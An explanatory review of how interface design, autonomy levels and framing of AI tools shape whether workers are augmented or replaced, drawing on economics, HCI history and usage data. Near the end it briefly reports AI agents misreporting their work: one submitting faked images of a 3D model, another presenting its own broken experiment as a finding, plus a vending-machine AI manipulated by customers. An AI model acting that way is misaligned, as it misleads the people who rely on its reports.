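# How the interface and framing of AI tools affect whether they augment or replace workers

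## What it means for an AI tool to augment or replace a worker

Most workplace AI tools are built on general-purpose models, and a developer can use the same model to build an assistant that helps a skilled worker or a system that does the work in that person's place. The developer decides what appears on the screen and which steps the software may take without asking, and the seller decides what to call the product. Economists, management scholars and human–computer interaction researchers have examined how such choices change the way people work. There is far less evidence on whether these choices also change how many people firms employ.

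Suppose two companies license the same language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to build customer support tools. The first company's tool reads each customer's message and drafts a reply in a side panel, where a support worker edits, discards or sends it. The second company's tool answers customers itself, issues refunds up to a set limit, and hands a conversation to a person only when it gets stuck. The model is equally capable in both products, but their interfaces differ. An interface is everything through which a person gives work to an AI, sees what it does and corrects it. The products may also differ in framing, which is how people name and describe an AI and can change while the technology stays the same. For example, the first company might call its product a copilot, and the second might call its product a digital support agent.

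A task is a unit of work, such as answering one billing query. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a support job also includes calming angry callers, noticing that forty complaints have one cause, and showing a new colleague how refunds work. Automation means the AI does a task that a person used to do. Augmentation means the person still does the task, but does it better, faster or at a higher level with the AI. Replacement means a firm employs fewer people for a kind of work because AI does it.

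Whether a tool automates or augments work depends on how broadly the task is defined. The drafting tool augments a worker who answers queries, but it automates the writing of first drafts. The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) acknowledge in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that a task is a notional unit that can be defined broadly or narrowly. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) is more critical, calling the whole distinction "conceptually vague, empirically undertested" and poorly supported by economic history. This criticism is stronger against labeling an entire product "augmenting" than against a claim that names the task and the worker.

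### Why automating a task need not replace the worker

Acemoglu and colleagues recount how screenwriters welcomed one form of automation, the word processor, but resisted another, generative AI, to the point of a prolonged strike in 2023. Word processors saved labour but left writers the storytelling, which is the expertise that studios pay for and that AI threatens. Expertise here means the know-how that a particular task needs, and it earns a wage when it is both useful and scarce.

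An occupation can even gain workers when part of its work is automated. Ride-hailing apps removed the need for drivers to know the city, which opened the occupation to almost anyone with a car, a licence and a smartphone. Employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to the rest of the economy. Acemoglu and colleagues think the apps probably explain both trends, because they gave new drivers work and exposed established drivers to competition that their knowledge of the streets had kept out. Driverless cars automate the driving as well, and Acemoglu and colleagues think they could put both groups out of work.

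Augmentation can also lead to job losses. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, cites a study of a support centre where generative AI raised productivity by 14 percent on average. If the number of queries stayed the same, the centre could manage with about 12 percent fewer people, even though a person still handled every query. Whether it would cut anyone depends on factors outside the tool, such as how long customers now wait, whether cheaper support brings in more queries, and what else the staff could usefully do. A firm cannot tell from a productivity gain alone whether a tool automates or augments work, because both can raise output per hour of labour, as Brynjolfsson notes in *The Turing Trap* (2022).

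Novices in the same support centre gained more than the average, at 34 percent, and Espinal Maya explains that the AI passed on to them the unwritten knowledge of experienced colleagues. The AI clearly augments these novices, but a firm that can get near-expert answers from new hires has less reason to pay extra for experts. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories by such effects on expertise.

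### Three routes from the screen to the job

How a tool looks and what people call it could affect jobs through the worker, the manager or the developer.

How workers use a tool each day also affects whether it augments or replaces them. A support worker with a drafting tool may check every draft against the customer's account, or may send forty drafts an hour without checking them, which turns the assistant the firm bought into an automatic reply system. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept AI output that they could and should have corrected. Even without over-reliance, a tool can replace some of a worker's effort. In another experiment that Espinal Maya cites, ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40 percent, mostly by doing the rough drafting for people rather than by complementing their skills. He reads such results as evidence that design matters, but they are weaker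 evidence than he suggests, since a gap between novices and veterans using the same tool reflects their experience. To isolate the effect of the interface, an experimenter has to give similar people different interfaces.

Managers decide who may act on the AI's output, how much of it gets checked and how many workers to keep. Espinal Maya imagines two manufacturers with similar staff and the same spending on generative AI. In Firm A, the AI's recommendations go to supervisors, and workers receive instructions. In Firm B, operators see the recommendations with an explanation, may override them, and feed corrections back into the system. Firm B also reviews every quarter which tasks people should do and which the machine should do. In this hypothetical, Firm B does better on productivity, staff turnover and innovation.

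His model puts the difference into one expression. Earlier versions of it described the boost that AI gives to workers as φ(D), a function only of D, the amount of AI a firm has installed. He replaces this with

φ(D, W) = φ₀(D) · g(W, H)

where W stands for the design of the workplace (the interface, decision authority, the division of tasks, feedback and learning, and the psychological and social environment) and H for the staff's capacity for the kind of thinking that AI can amplify. Good design multiplies the benefit of the technology, and it multiplies it more when H is large. A firm whose staff do mostly routine mental work therefore has less to gain from giving them control, and may sensibly decide, from its own point of view, not to bother.

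Espinal Maya says the two firms are "not hypothetical", but the studies he cites for them each look at a particular tool or task, and none compares a matched pair of companies. The managers' route is plausible but little studied. His review of 120 papers found only 14 that bear directly on decision authority and 4 on how firms divide work between people and AI.

Managers can buy only the AI tools that developers have built. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) draw on an analysis of 24,758 AI patents from about a decade and report that most fit tasks suited to replacement. Patents that reinforce existing technology cluster around predictable tasks that people do alone, and hardly any concern collaborative work. What inventors patent may differ a good deal from what firms later install, so the count is better evidence of the direction of invention than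 of effects on jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute that direction to commercial incentives and to the field's ambition to build machines that exceed all human abilities.

### The idea of augmentation

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that computers could extend human thought through a close partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while machines did the routine work. Licklider had kept a record of his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

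Licklider also described how such a partnership fails. In some large automated systems of his day, the people who remained were there "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these systems semi-automatic, meaning that their builders had aimed for full automation and fallen short. The description fits a support worker who spends the day on conversations that a chatbot could not finish. Licklider expected even successful partnerships to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most of its functions eventually, and guessed that the interim might last 10, 15 or 500 years.

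*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) gave the idea its name and a wider definition. It defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. Engelbart's example is an architect designing a building for a steep hillside on a screen. The computer redraws the excavation as he works and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but the architect makes every design decision. Engelbart listed four means of augmentation: artifacts (physical tools), language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person using the other three, so by his standard a firm that installs software without training its workers has only partly augmented them.

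Both accounts leave out what happens to the workers whose tasks the machine takes over. Licklider's time log includes hours he spent instructing an assistant how to plot graphs, and Engelbart called the architect's computer a "clerk". A machine that augments the scientist takes over the assistant's plotting. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* raises the same difficulty about industrial machinery, where describing the operator of a frame as augmented would overlook the several workers whose livelihoods the machine displaced.

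By the 1990s the argument had moved to how much users should hand over to software. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) set out the two positions in a pair of conference debates, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users point at things on the screen, see the result within a tenth of a second and can undo it. His FilmFinder, for example, showed about 1,500 films as dots on a chart, which users narrowed down with sliders. He argued that people who feel in control will take responsibility for their decisions.

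Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate tasks, including the choices involved in doing them. She proposed software agents, programs that learn a user's preferences and act while the user does something else. One of her agents sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask for $12, go no lower than $9 and hold firm until the end of two months. (Today "agent" usually means an AI system that uses software tools to carry out many steps by itself towards a goal set by a person.) Maes answered the worry that users would give up control by saying that she also gives up some control to a car mechanic, and does not mind as long as the car runs. She accepted that she would never learn to fix cars that way, but said she would rather learn other things.

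Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title suggests. Maes called the approaches complementary and said that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman accepted adaptive software beneath the interface, provided that the controls stayed predictable. He still objected to framing the computer as a person, saying that such interfaces mislead designers, deceive users and weaken users' sense of responsibility. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far had been nearly invisible.

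### Levels of automation

Engineers had meanwhile been asking how much of a decision to give to a machine. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the scale became the standard reference. Here each level is paired with an equivalent from a support desk.

| Level | What the computer does | On a support desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The worker writes the reply alone |
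| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every standard reply |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows three |
| 4 | Recommends one | It shows one draft |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It sends the draft when the worker clicks |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It sends the draft after 30 seconds |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It replies and notifies the worker |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | It replies and keeps a log |
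| 9 | Acts, and reports if it determines that it should | It replies and flags some cases |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the person | It replies, and no worker is involved |

The only difference between levels 5 and 6 is a countdown; the model and the draft are the same. If the worker is away, the queue stops at level 5, but at level 6 the replies still go out when the countdown ends, so a manager can put one person in charge of several queues.

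Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A support tool can be highly automated at the first stage, fetching a customer's whole order history unasked, and still leave the refund decision to a person. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a worker who used to write replies may now approve them instead.

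Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, challenged the scale's assumption that more computer control must mean less human control. He proposed two separate axes, and argued that complex, poorly understood work needs designs that score high on both. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) illustrates this with the digital camera, which handles light and stabilisation automatically while the photographer decides what picture to take. At one of the 1997 debates, a colleague used Shneiderman's autofocus camera without knowing that it focused only on a small area in the centre, and came back with almost no usable photographs. High automation and high control seem able to go together when the user knows how the automation works. However, the two axes don't measure how many workers are needed. A support worker who steers twenty automated conversations from a good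 dashboard has high automation and high control, but may be doing work that several colleagues used to do.

For today's AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as something that developers choose, separately from what the agent is capable of. They hold the model, its tools and the computer constant, give the agent one request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022), and vary only the role of the user:

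- As an operator, the user plans the research and does it, and the agent offers search terms or summaries along the way.
- As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, divides the work with it and can take over any part.
- As a consultant, the user comments and requests changes, while the agent leads and may offer no way to take over.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs permission in specified situations.
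- As an observer, the user can only monitor.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these five levels and sets stricter controls as autonomy rises. Feng and colleagues suggest the operator's role for high-stakes expert work and for people who are still building a skill, because the human still does the planning. They illustrate each role with hypothetical scenarios but did not test whether people given a role would keep to it.

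## How a tool's design changes the value of the worker who uses it

About 161,000 people worked as aircraft mechanics and technicians in the United States in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The job takes vocational training and federal exams, and people who have not passed the exams work under a certified mechanic. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for these technicians. All three help keep aircraft or spacecraft fit to fly, but each affects the value of a technician's training differently.

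### Three imaginary tools for aircraft repair

The Aviation Maintenance Automator leaves the technician only the physical part of a repair. Cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat feed the AI, which directs the work step by step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. The developers eventually want robots to do the physical part too. Until then, airlines still need people, but those people only have to use basic tools and follow instructions. Pay falls because airlines have no reason to pay a certified technician's wage for training they no longer need. Acemoglu and colleagues expect pay to fall even if the robots never work and airlines hire more technicians. Established technicians now compete with almost anyone, though some of the newcomers would otherwise have had worse-paid jobs.

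The AMT Assistant (AMT is the trade's abbreviation for these technicians) helps people who already know the work. Technicians upload test data, photographs and notes from the aircraft bay, and the AI asks questions, recommends tests and repairs, and completes the paperwork. It also generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. Technicians still need training and experience, but they can tackle rare faults that were previously too difficult for them, which should support their pay. Juniors gain the most, because they can attempt repairs that airlines used to reserve for veterans. Veterans then face more competition for that work, which could lower their pay.

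AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft. They practise in a simulator and later get real-time help on the job, although they still need supervision and field experience. The expertise is new and in demand in the growing spaceflight industry, so pay should rise. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so the trainees face little competition. In a few years they will be the established workers, and may resent a later version of the tool that trains their rivals faster.

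The Automator and the Assistant could run on the same model, but they differ in who makes the diagnosis. The Automator issues an instruction, while the Assistant offers a recommendation that the technician needs training to judge. Liftoff differs from the Assistant mainly in the demand for spacecraft technicians, which no designer controls. If launch companies stopped hiring, the same simulator would train people for jobs that did not exist.

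Acemoglu and colleagues also compare two real products. Empowerment Companion coaches cleaners through their work orders. It suggests a product for a stubborn grease stain, shows a video of the technique, and uses computer vision to check that the work meets the contract. Amazon uses an app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little as technology, and they attribute the difference to intention. They regard only the Companion as potentially good for workers, but admit that employers might find it more profitable to use it the way Amazon uses Flex. This is plausible because a manager could use the same record of finished work to coach a cleaner or to discipline one.

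There is little evidence on how even the tools already in use affect pay. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has built an assistant for electricians and engineers that resembles the AMT Assistant. Engineers reportedly finish maintenance reports in half the time, but there are no data on the tool's effect on wages.

A food delivery platform in China provides better evidence, though on performance rather than pay. Couriers have to phone customers to get into locked buildings, and hearing-impaired couriers completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews than colleagues with similar experience. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot to its app that converts speech to text and text to speech during calls. The gap in reviews closed, and the hearing-impaired couriers, who tend to stay on the platform longer, began to outperform the others. The chatbot automated a minor task that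 had kept these couriers from making full use of their other skills.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories, with examples mostly from electrical work. In the table, "labour's share" means the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines and software.

| Category | What the technology does | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share |
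|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at tasks they already do | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating | Moves tasks from workers to machines | A robot that installs cables | Down | Down |
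| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A device with which a technician reads a patient's blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for experts | Up or down |
| Task-creating | Creates tasks that need new expertise | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Up | Up |

All five raise output per hour, but higher output does not guarantee higher pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better cable stripper lets electricians install 50 percent more cable an hour, and that competition among them lowers the price per metre by 40 percent. They would then earn 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much per hour as before. If the price fell by only 20 percent, they would earn 1.2 times as much. A tool that augments workers exactly as its designers intended can therefore either raise or lower their pay.

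Task-creating technology is the only category that Acemoglu and colleagues call unambiguously good for workers. Fibre optics sped up the old wiring work, but it also required people to plan, install and maintain new networks, which few knew how to do. Another example is data science, a job title that dates from 2008. By 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

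Acemoglu and colleagues' use of the word "unambiguously" depends partly on how they define a new task. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. They consider these jobs closer to more work than to new work, because people could learn them quickly and the pay was therefore low. A new task raises pay only if it requires scarce expertise. School crossing guards, who train for one to three days, earn about $40,000, while air traffic controllers, who train for years, earn about $145,000.

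New tasks may also go to different people from those who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation in the United States displaced mainly production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required far more education. New tasks can therefore raise total demand for labour without helping displaced workers such as typists.

Most real tools fit several categories, and an employer can move a tool from one to another without changing the software. For example, the United States patent office began giving its examiners AI search tools in 2021, including one that finds earlier inventions similar to a new application even when the documents use different terms. This tool makes examiners' judgement more valuable if they spend the time they save on deeper comparisons, but it only saves labour if they do the same work faster. Johnson told MIT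 Sloan, where he teaches, that the outcome depends on what leaders want to do with AI.

### When automation helps less skilled workers

Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that AI built to match human abilities makes machines better substitutes for workers, who then lose bargaining power. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) replied in *The Turing Transformation* that a designer's aim to automate or augment is a poor predictor of who gains, because "one worker's automation is another's augmentation".

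In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and a firm needs equal amounts of both. Only specialists can do one of the tasks well, while anyone can do the other. Before AI, firms hire only specialists and have them do both tasks, because splitting the job between two people is too wasteful. AI then takes over the specialist task.

Some invented numbers show the effect. A specialist produces $100 of output per shift and earns between $60 and $100 of it, depending on bargaining. Two other people lack the skill and earn $60 each elsewhere. With the AI doing the specialist task, all three can spend the whole shift on the other one. This would double output to $200 each, but splitting the job between person and machine loses 40 percent of that, leaving $120. The AI costs a quarter of what remains, leaving $90. In the model's notation, each worker ends up with

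2(1 − β)(1 − c)

times the specialist's old output, where β is the loss from splitting the job and c is the cost of the AI per unit of output. Here that is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.9.

If workers receive all of this, the two newcomers gain $30 each, and a specialist who used to earn the full $100 loses $10. The industry employs three people instead of one, total pay rises, and inequality falls. This happens even though the developer set out to automate the most skilled part of the job. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person.

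The result depends on who else could do the job and who keeps the gain. Where every worker is already a specialist, automating the special skill brings in nobody new and can lower wages. If the AI's seller could charge enough to take the whole gain, everyone would earn $60, which would leave the newcomers where they started and the specialist up to $40 worse off. Agrawal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the owners of AI will have that much market power.

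AI could open up skills to workers who lack them. An AI that diagnoses illness might reduce the value of the skill that sets doctors apart, but it might also give more responsibility, and possibly better pay, to nurses, who held about 3 million jobs in the United States in 2021, compared with 760,000 for physicians and surgeons. Machine translation competes with translators, but it raised exports by sellers on eBay by 17.5 percent. AI turned one garbled line from a British landscaper with poor literacy into a polite, correctly punctuated email to a client. By contrast, computers and the internet count as augmentation because they did things that people could not do, yet they mostly benefited educated workers and helped to reduce middle-wage employment.

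Agrawal and colleagues chose these cases to show that their argument is plausible, and they don't claim that it describes the usual effect of AI. But the cases do show that a developer's intention cannot determine the outcome. Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of this. Their expertise-levelling category covers the same mechanism, and they acknowledge that even the Automator would open aircraft repair to new people. But they don't call a tool pro-worker when it lowers the value of existing expertise, whereas Agrawal and colleagues give more weight to the people who had been kept out because they lacked that expertise.

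The examples from both sides leave a task for less skilled newcomers to do. In a call centre that Agrawal and colleagues describe, the AI suggests the answer and the worker explains it politely to the customer. If the AI also talked to the customer, it would take away the task that the newcomers had moved into.

### When a firm gains by keeping the worker

Whether a firm keeps the worker at all depends on how much better the work is with the person than without. Let V be the monthly value of the work after subtracting losses from mistakes and the cost of the AI. The firm gains by keeping the person if

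V(person with AI) − V(AI alone) > cost of the person.

A hypothetical firm makes 1,000 refund decisions a month and loses $100 on each wrong one. A worker who reviews the AI's decisions costs $5,000 a month. The AI alone gets 8 percent of decisions wrong. With a poor interface, which might show only "approve" or "refuse", the worker catches few mistakes, and together they get 7 percent wrong. With a good interface, which might show the order history and the relevant rule beside each decision, they get 2 percent wrong. Later the firm buys a better model that gets 3 percent wrong alone, or 1 percent with the worker and the good interface.

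| | Errors a month, AI alone | Errors a month, person with AI | Losses avoided | After paying the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor interface | 80 | 70 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |
| Good interface | 80 | 20 | $6,000 | +$1,000 |
| Good interface, better AI | 30 | 10 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |

With the first AI, the worker is worth the wage only when using the good interface, although the model, the person and the wage are the same with either interface. With the better AI, the worker and AI together make fewer mistakes than before, but the worker is no longer worth the wage. To be worth $5,000, the worker has to lower the error rate by at least five percentage points. That is impossible with any interface once the AI alone errs less than 5 percent of the time, even if the worker and AI together never make a mistake.

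Costlier mistakes can reverse the result. If each mistake cost $1,000 instead of $100, the worker would need to lower the error rate by only half a percentage point. Lowering it from 3 percent to 1 percent would save $20,000 a month.

The example also shows that a firm may be willing to pay little for a good interface. The good screen avoids $5,000 more in losses each month than the poor one. But a firm that can dismiss the worker compares the good screen with running the AI alone, which makes the screen worth only $1,000 a month, even though the worker's job depends on it. Such a firm has a weak incentive to pay for the design that keeps the person employed, even without the market failures that Acemoglu and colleagues blame for too much automation.

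A job can pass the test and still pay poorly. The Aviation Maintenance Automator cannot turn a screw, so the person who does adds nearly all the value of the repair. The airline keeps someone in the role but pays them little, because almost anyone could do it. The difference in V is the most a firm would pay the worker, and the scarcity of the worker's expertise affects how much of that amount they get.

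The rule also omits several things that matter to a real firm:

- Liability can require a person whatever the error rates, for example if a regulator insists on a certified mechanic's signature or a court would blame the firm for leaving a decision to software.
- Training makes a worker's value today a poor guide to their value later. A junior who catches few mistakes this year may be learning to handle the cases that the AI gets wrong, and a firm that drops all its juniors may run out of experts.
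- Demand may grow as decisions get cheaper. With the better AI, a worker who could review 2,500 decisions a month at the same accuracy would prevent 50 mistakes and just cover the $5,000. The firm would still need fewer reviewers per decision.
- New tasks can use the time that the AI frees. The reviewer might notice that most refunds concern one faulty product and get it fixed, which would not show up in the error rate for refunds.

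### Whether unreliability makes AI a better collaborator

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be "more effective at collaboration than at automation" in most cases. Older software follows exact rules, but modern AI learns from examples and improvises, which they say makes it less trustworthy on its own. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless almost all the time, and that nobody would accept a spreadsheet that made up numbers. They cite an AI-run vending machine that customers persuaded to stock live fish and give away PlayStations. A collaborative tool can be useful even if it is far less reliable, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor without being infallible.

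However, an AI's unreliability makes a worker more valuable only if the worker can catch its mistakes. In the refund example, the AI was least reliable when the poor interface made the worker not worth keeping. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves point out that some combinations of people and AI do worse than the person or the AI alone.

AI has also become much better at finishing work on its own since they made the argument in February 2026. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI result with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

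According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for the newer Fable 5.2.

The improvement came from changes to the test setup as well as better models. In the July test, a second AI reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until the work passed or the money ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. For a firm, these additions are part of the product, and the second AI automates some of the checking that a human collaborator would otherwise do.

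At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the agent still fails on most projects, but it can save a firm labour. Suppose that 100 projects would each take a person 11.5 hours, or 1,150 hours in all, that checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and that a person redoes every failed project from scratch. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, the firm needs 1,221 hours, more than if people did all the work by hand. At 41.3 percent it needs about 775 hours, a third less than by hand. Automation can save labour here long before it is nearly flawless, provided that checking is quick and a failed attempt does no harm. The requirement for near-perfection makes more sense for surgery, where a failed attempt cannot simply be redone.

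People still have to do much of the checking. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges on the July results, the judges overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Such a project needs a reviewer who can use the professional software, so some of the original expertise keeps its value, though the firm may need fewer people who have it.

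Tests at the research group Epoch AI show how a firm hands over some tasks to AI and keeps others. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six AI models 11 tasks from their own workplace (counts from Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who knows how to run such experiments adds a lot to an AI that makes this kind of mistake.

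Hong and colleagues left basic chart-making out of the evaluation because AI could already do it. Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Bad charts are easy to spot and quick to redo. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models Epoch tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for employees.

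AI's remaining weaknesses are also changing. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". A careful junior can catch an invented number in a spreadsheet by looking up the source, but catching a flawed experimental design takes someone who could have designed the experiment properly. As AI improves, firms may therefore have less use for people who catch simple mistakes, while experts who recognise subtle ones keep their value for longer.

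Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the division of work between people and AI will shift as the technology matures, but they doubt that machines will soon exceed all human abilities. Their claim about unreliability is strongest where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and much weaker for work that a firm can easily check and redo. Their case for new tasks does not depend on AI staying unreliable in old ones. The AMT Assistant learns from a vast set of repairs by experienced technicians, and far fewer such records exist for spacecraft. A technician trained with Liftoff would therefore probably add more to the AI's work than an aircraft technician does, at least until an AI has enough spacecraft repairs to learn from.

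## How the kind of interface affects how much people delegate

A worker's expertise adds to what an AI does only if the worker has a chance to apply that expertise. A technician can reject the AMT Assistant's recommendation if they read it before picking up a tool, but not if they hear about the repair after the aircraft has left. Language models reach workers mainly through four kinds of interface: inline suggestions, chat, agents and programmatic access. These differ in when a person can step in and how much effort that takes. Usage data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show that people delegate more of the work in some interfaces than in others, though it is harder to tell whether the interface is the reason.

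### Four ways to write the same blog post

Suppose a worker at a software company has to write a post for the company's website about a new feature that exports invoices.

Inline suggestions, which programmers call autocomplete, appear inside the document. When the worker types "You can now export", the software suggests "your invoices as a spreadsheet" in grey text. The worker presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The software offers nothing until the worker types, so the worker can and must direct the writing every few words. The worker therefore decides what the document covers, in what order, and when to stop.

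In a chat, the worker describes the post, pastes in some notes about the feature and gets a complete draft. Then the model stops. The worker reads the draft, asks for a shorter opening, corrects the launch date, reads the next version and copies the text to the website. The model makes many more of the choices than an inline tool does, including the structure and the tone, but the worker can change them after every reply. The worker also has to give the model the information it needs and move the result to where it will be used.

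A worker can give an agent a goal and access to some folders, and the agent then reads the release notes, looks at earlier posts for their style, writes a draft, tests the links and saves the file. If it has permission, it also publishes the post. The worker can steer at the start by setting the goal and the permissions, during the run by answering questions or interrupting, and at the end by reviewing the result. But an agent doesn't have to stop between steps, so a worker who wants to change something halfway has to notice it in time. Developers can make an agent stop more or less often, and the five user roles that Feng and colleagues describe differ largely in how often it stops.

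With programmatic access, a firm's own software calls the model through an API (application programming interface), so nobody types a prompt. For example, an engineer might write a program that sends the model the release notes and fixed instructions whenever the company launches a feature, then passes on the post the model writes. The engineer does the steering for every future post in advance. Whether the worker who used to write the posts has any say depends on whether the program sends the text to the worker's inbox or straight to the live website.

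Many products combine these interfaces. A code editor may offer autocomplete, a chat panel and an agent in one window, all running on the same model.

### How Anthropic measures delegation

Anthropic publishes a recurring study of how people use Claude, called the Economic Index. Claude reads a sample of anonymised conversations and assigns each to one of five patterns, which Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, define as follows:

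- Directive: the user gives Claude a task, and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: the user hands over a task and gives Claude feedback as needed.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on the task together.
- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks for feedback on their own work.

Directive conversations and feedback loops count as automation, and the other three patterns count as augmentation. The two categories can be hard to tell apart. A user who writes "edit this email" and then "make it more casual" is in a feedback loop, but a slightly longer exchange about the same email might count as task iteration.

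In the September 2025 edition, 77 percent of the API records showed automation and 12 percent showed augmentation. In Claude.ai, the chat product, the split was nearly even. The mix of work does not seem to explain this difference, although firms use the API more for coding and office administration and less for teaching and writing. Appel and colleagues compared the two task by task and found that automation was more common than augmentation for 97 percent of tasks in the API and 47 percent in chat.

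However, the 77 percent does not measure the share of work that firms do without a worker. Anthropic (2026) explains in the January edition, *Economic primitives*, that it analyses each prompt and reply on its own because API requests contain nothing that links them to earlier exchanges. A long exchange split into single pairs shows little back-and-forth, and the record ends when the model replies. The two customer support tools at the start of this account, one that drafts replies for a worker and one that answers customers itself, would probably both call the model through an API, and could leave the same record of a customer's message and a reply. If the worker then rewrote half of the draft, the record would not show it.

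The January edition added a measure closer to delegation, which Anthropic calls autonomy. Claude rates how much of the decision-making the user left to the AI, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Anthropic distinguishes this from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, because the user does none of the translating, but it leaves the AI little to decide.

In November 2025, API use was still far more automated than chat use, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. They also brought it bigger tasks, which Claude estimated would take a person working alone 3.1 hours, compared with 1.7 hours for API tasks. Many firms were apparently using the API for narrow tasks in which their engineers had already made most of the choices.

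### Whether people delegated less in 2026

Augmentation in Claude's chat product fell from 56 percent of conversations in January 2025 to 47 percent in August, then rose to 52 percent in November. By February 2026 it had reached 53 percent, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude instead of handing tasks over to it.

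Anthropic also changed the model that sorts the conversations, using Claude Sonnet 4 for the August ones and Sonnet 4.5 for the November ones. Anthropic considers the effect of such changes modest, but the fall in automation between August and November was also small. When Appel and colleagues had an older model, Sonnet 3.7, sort the August conversations again, the share of automation came out at 45 percent instead of 49. That four-point difference is as large as the whole fall. It doesn't prove that the change of model caused the fall, because Sonnet 4.5 may not sort the way Sonnet 3.7 does. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to run Sonnet 4.5 on the August conversations.

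Directive conversations fell further, from 39 to 32 percent, which is harder to attribute to the new classifier. But feedback loops, calculated by subtracting directive conversations from total automation, rose from about 10 to 13 percent. Some of the decline may therefore be a shift from one kind of automation to the other, either because users changed how they worked or because the classifier labeled conversations differently. The earlier rise in directive use, from 27 percent in late 2024 to 39 percent in August 2025, is better supported, since Appel and colleagues still found a significant increase with the older model.

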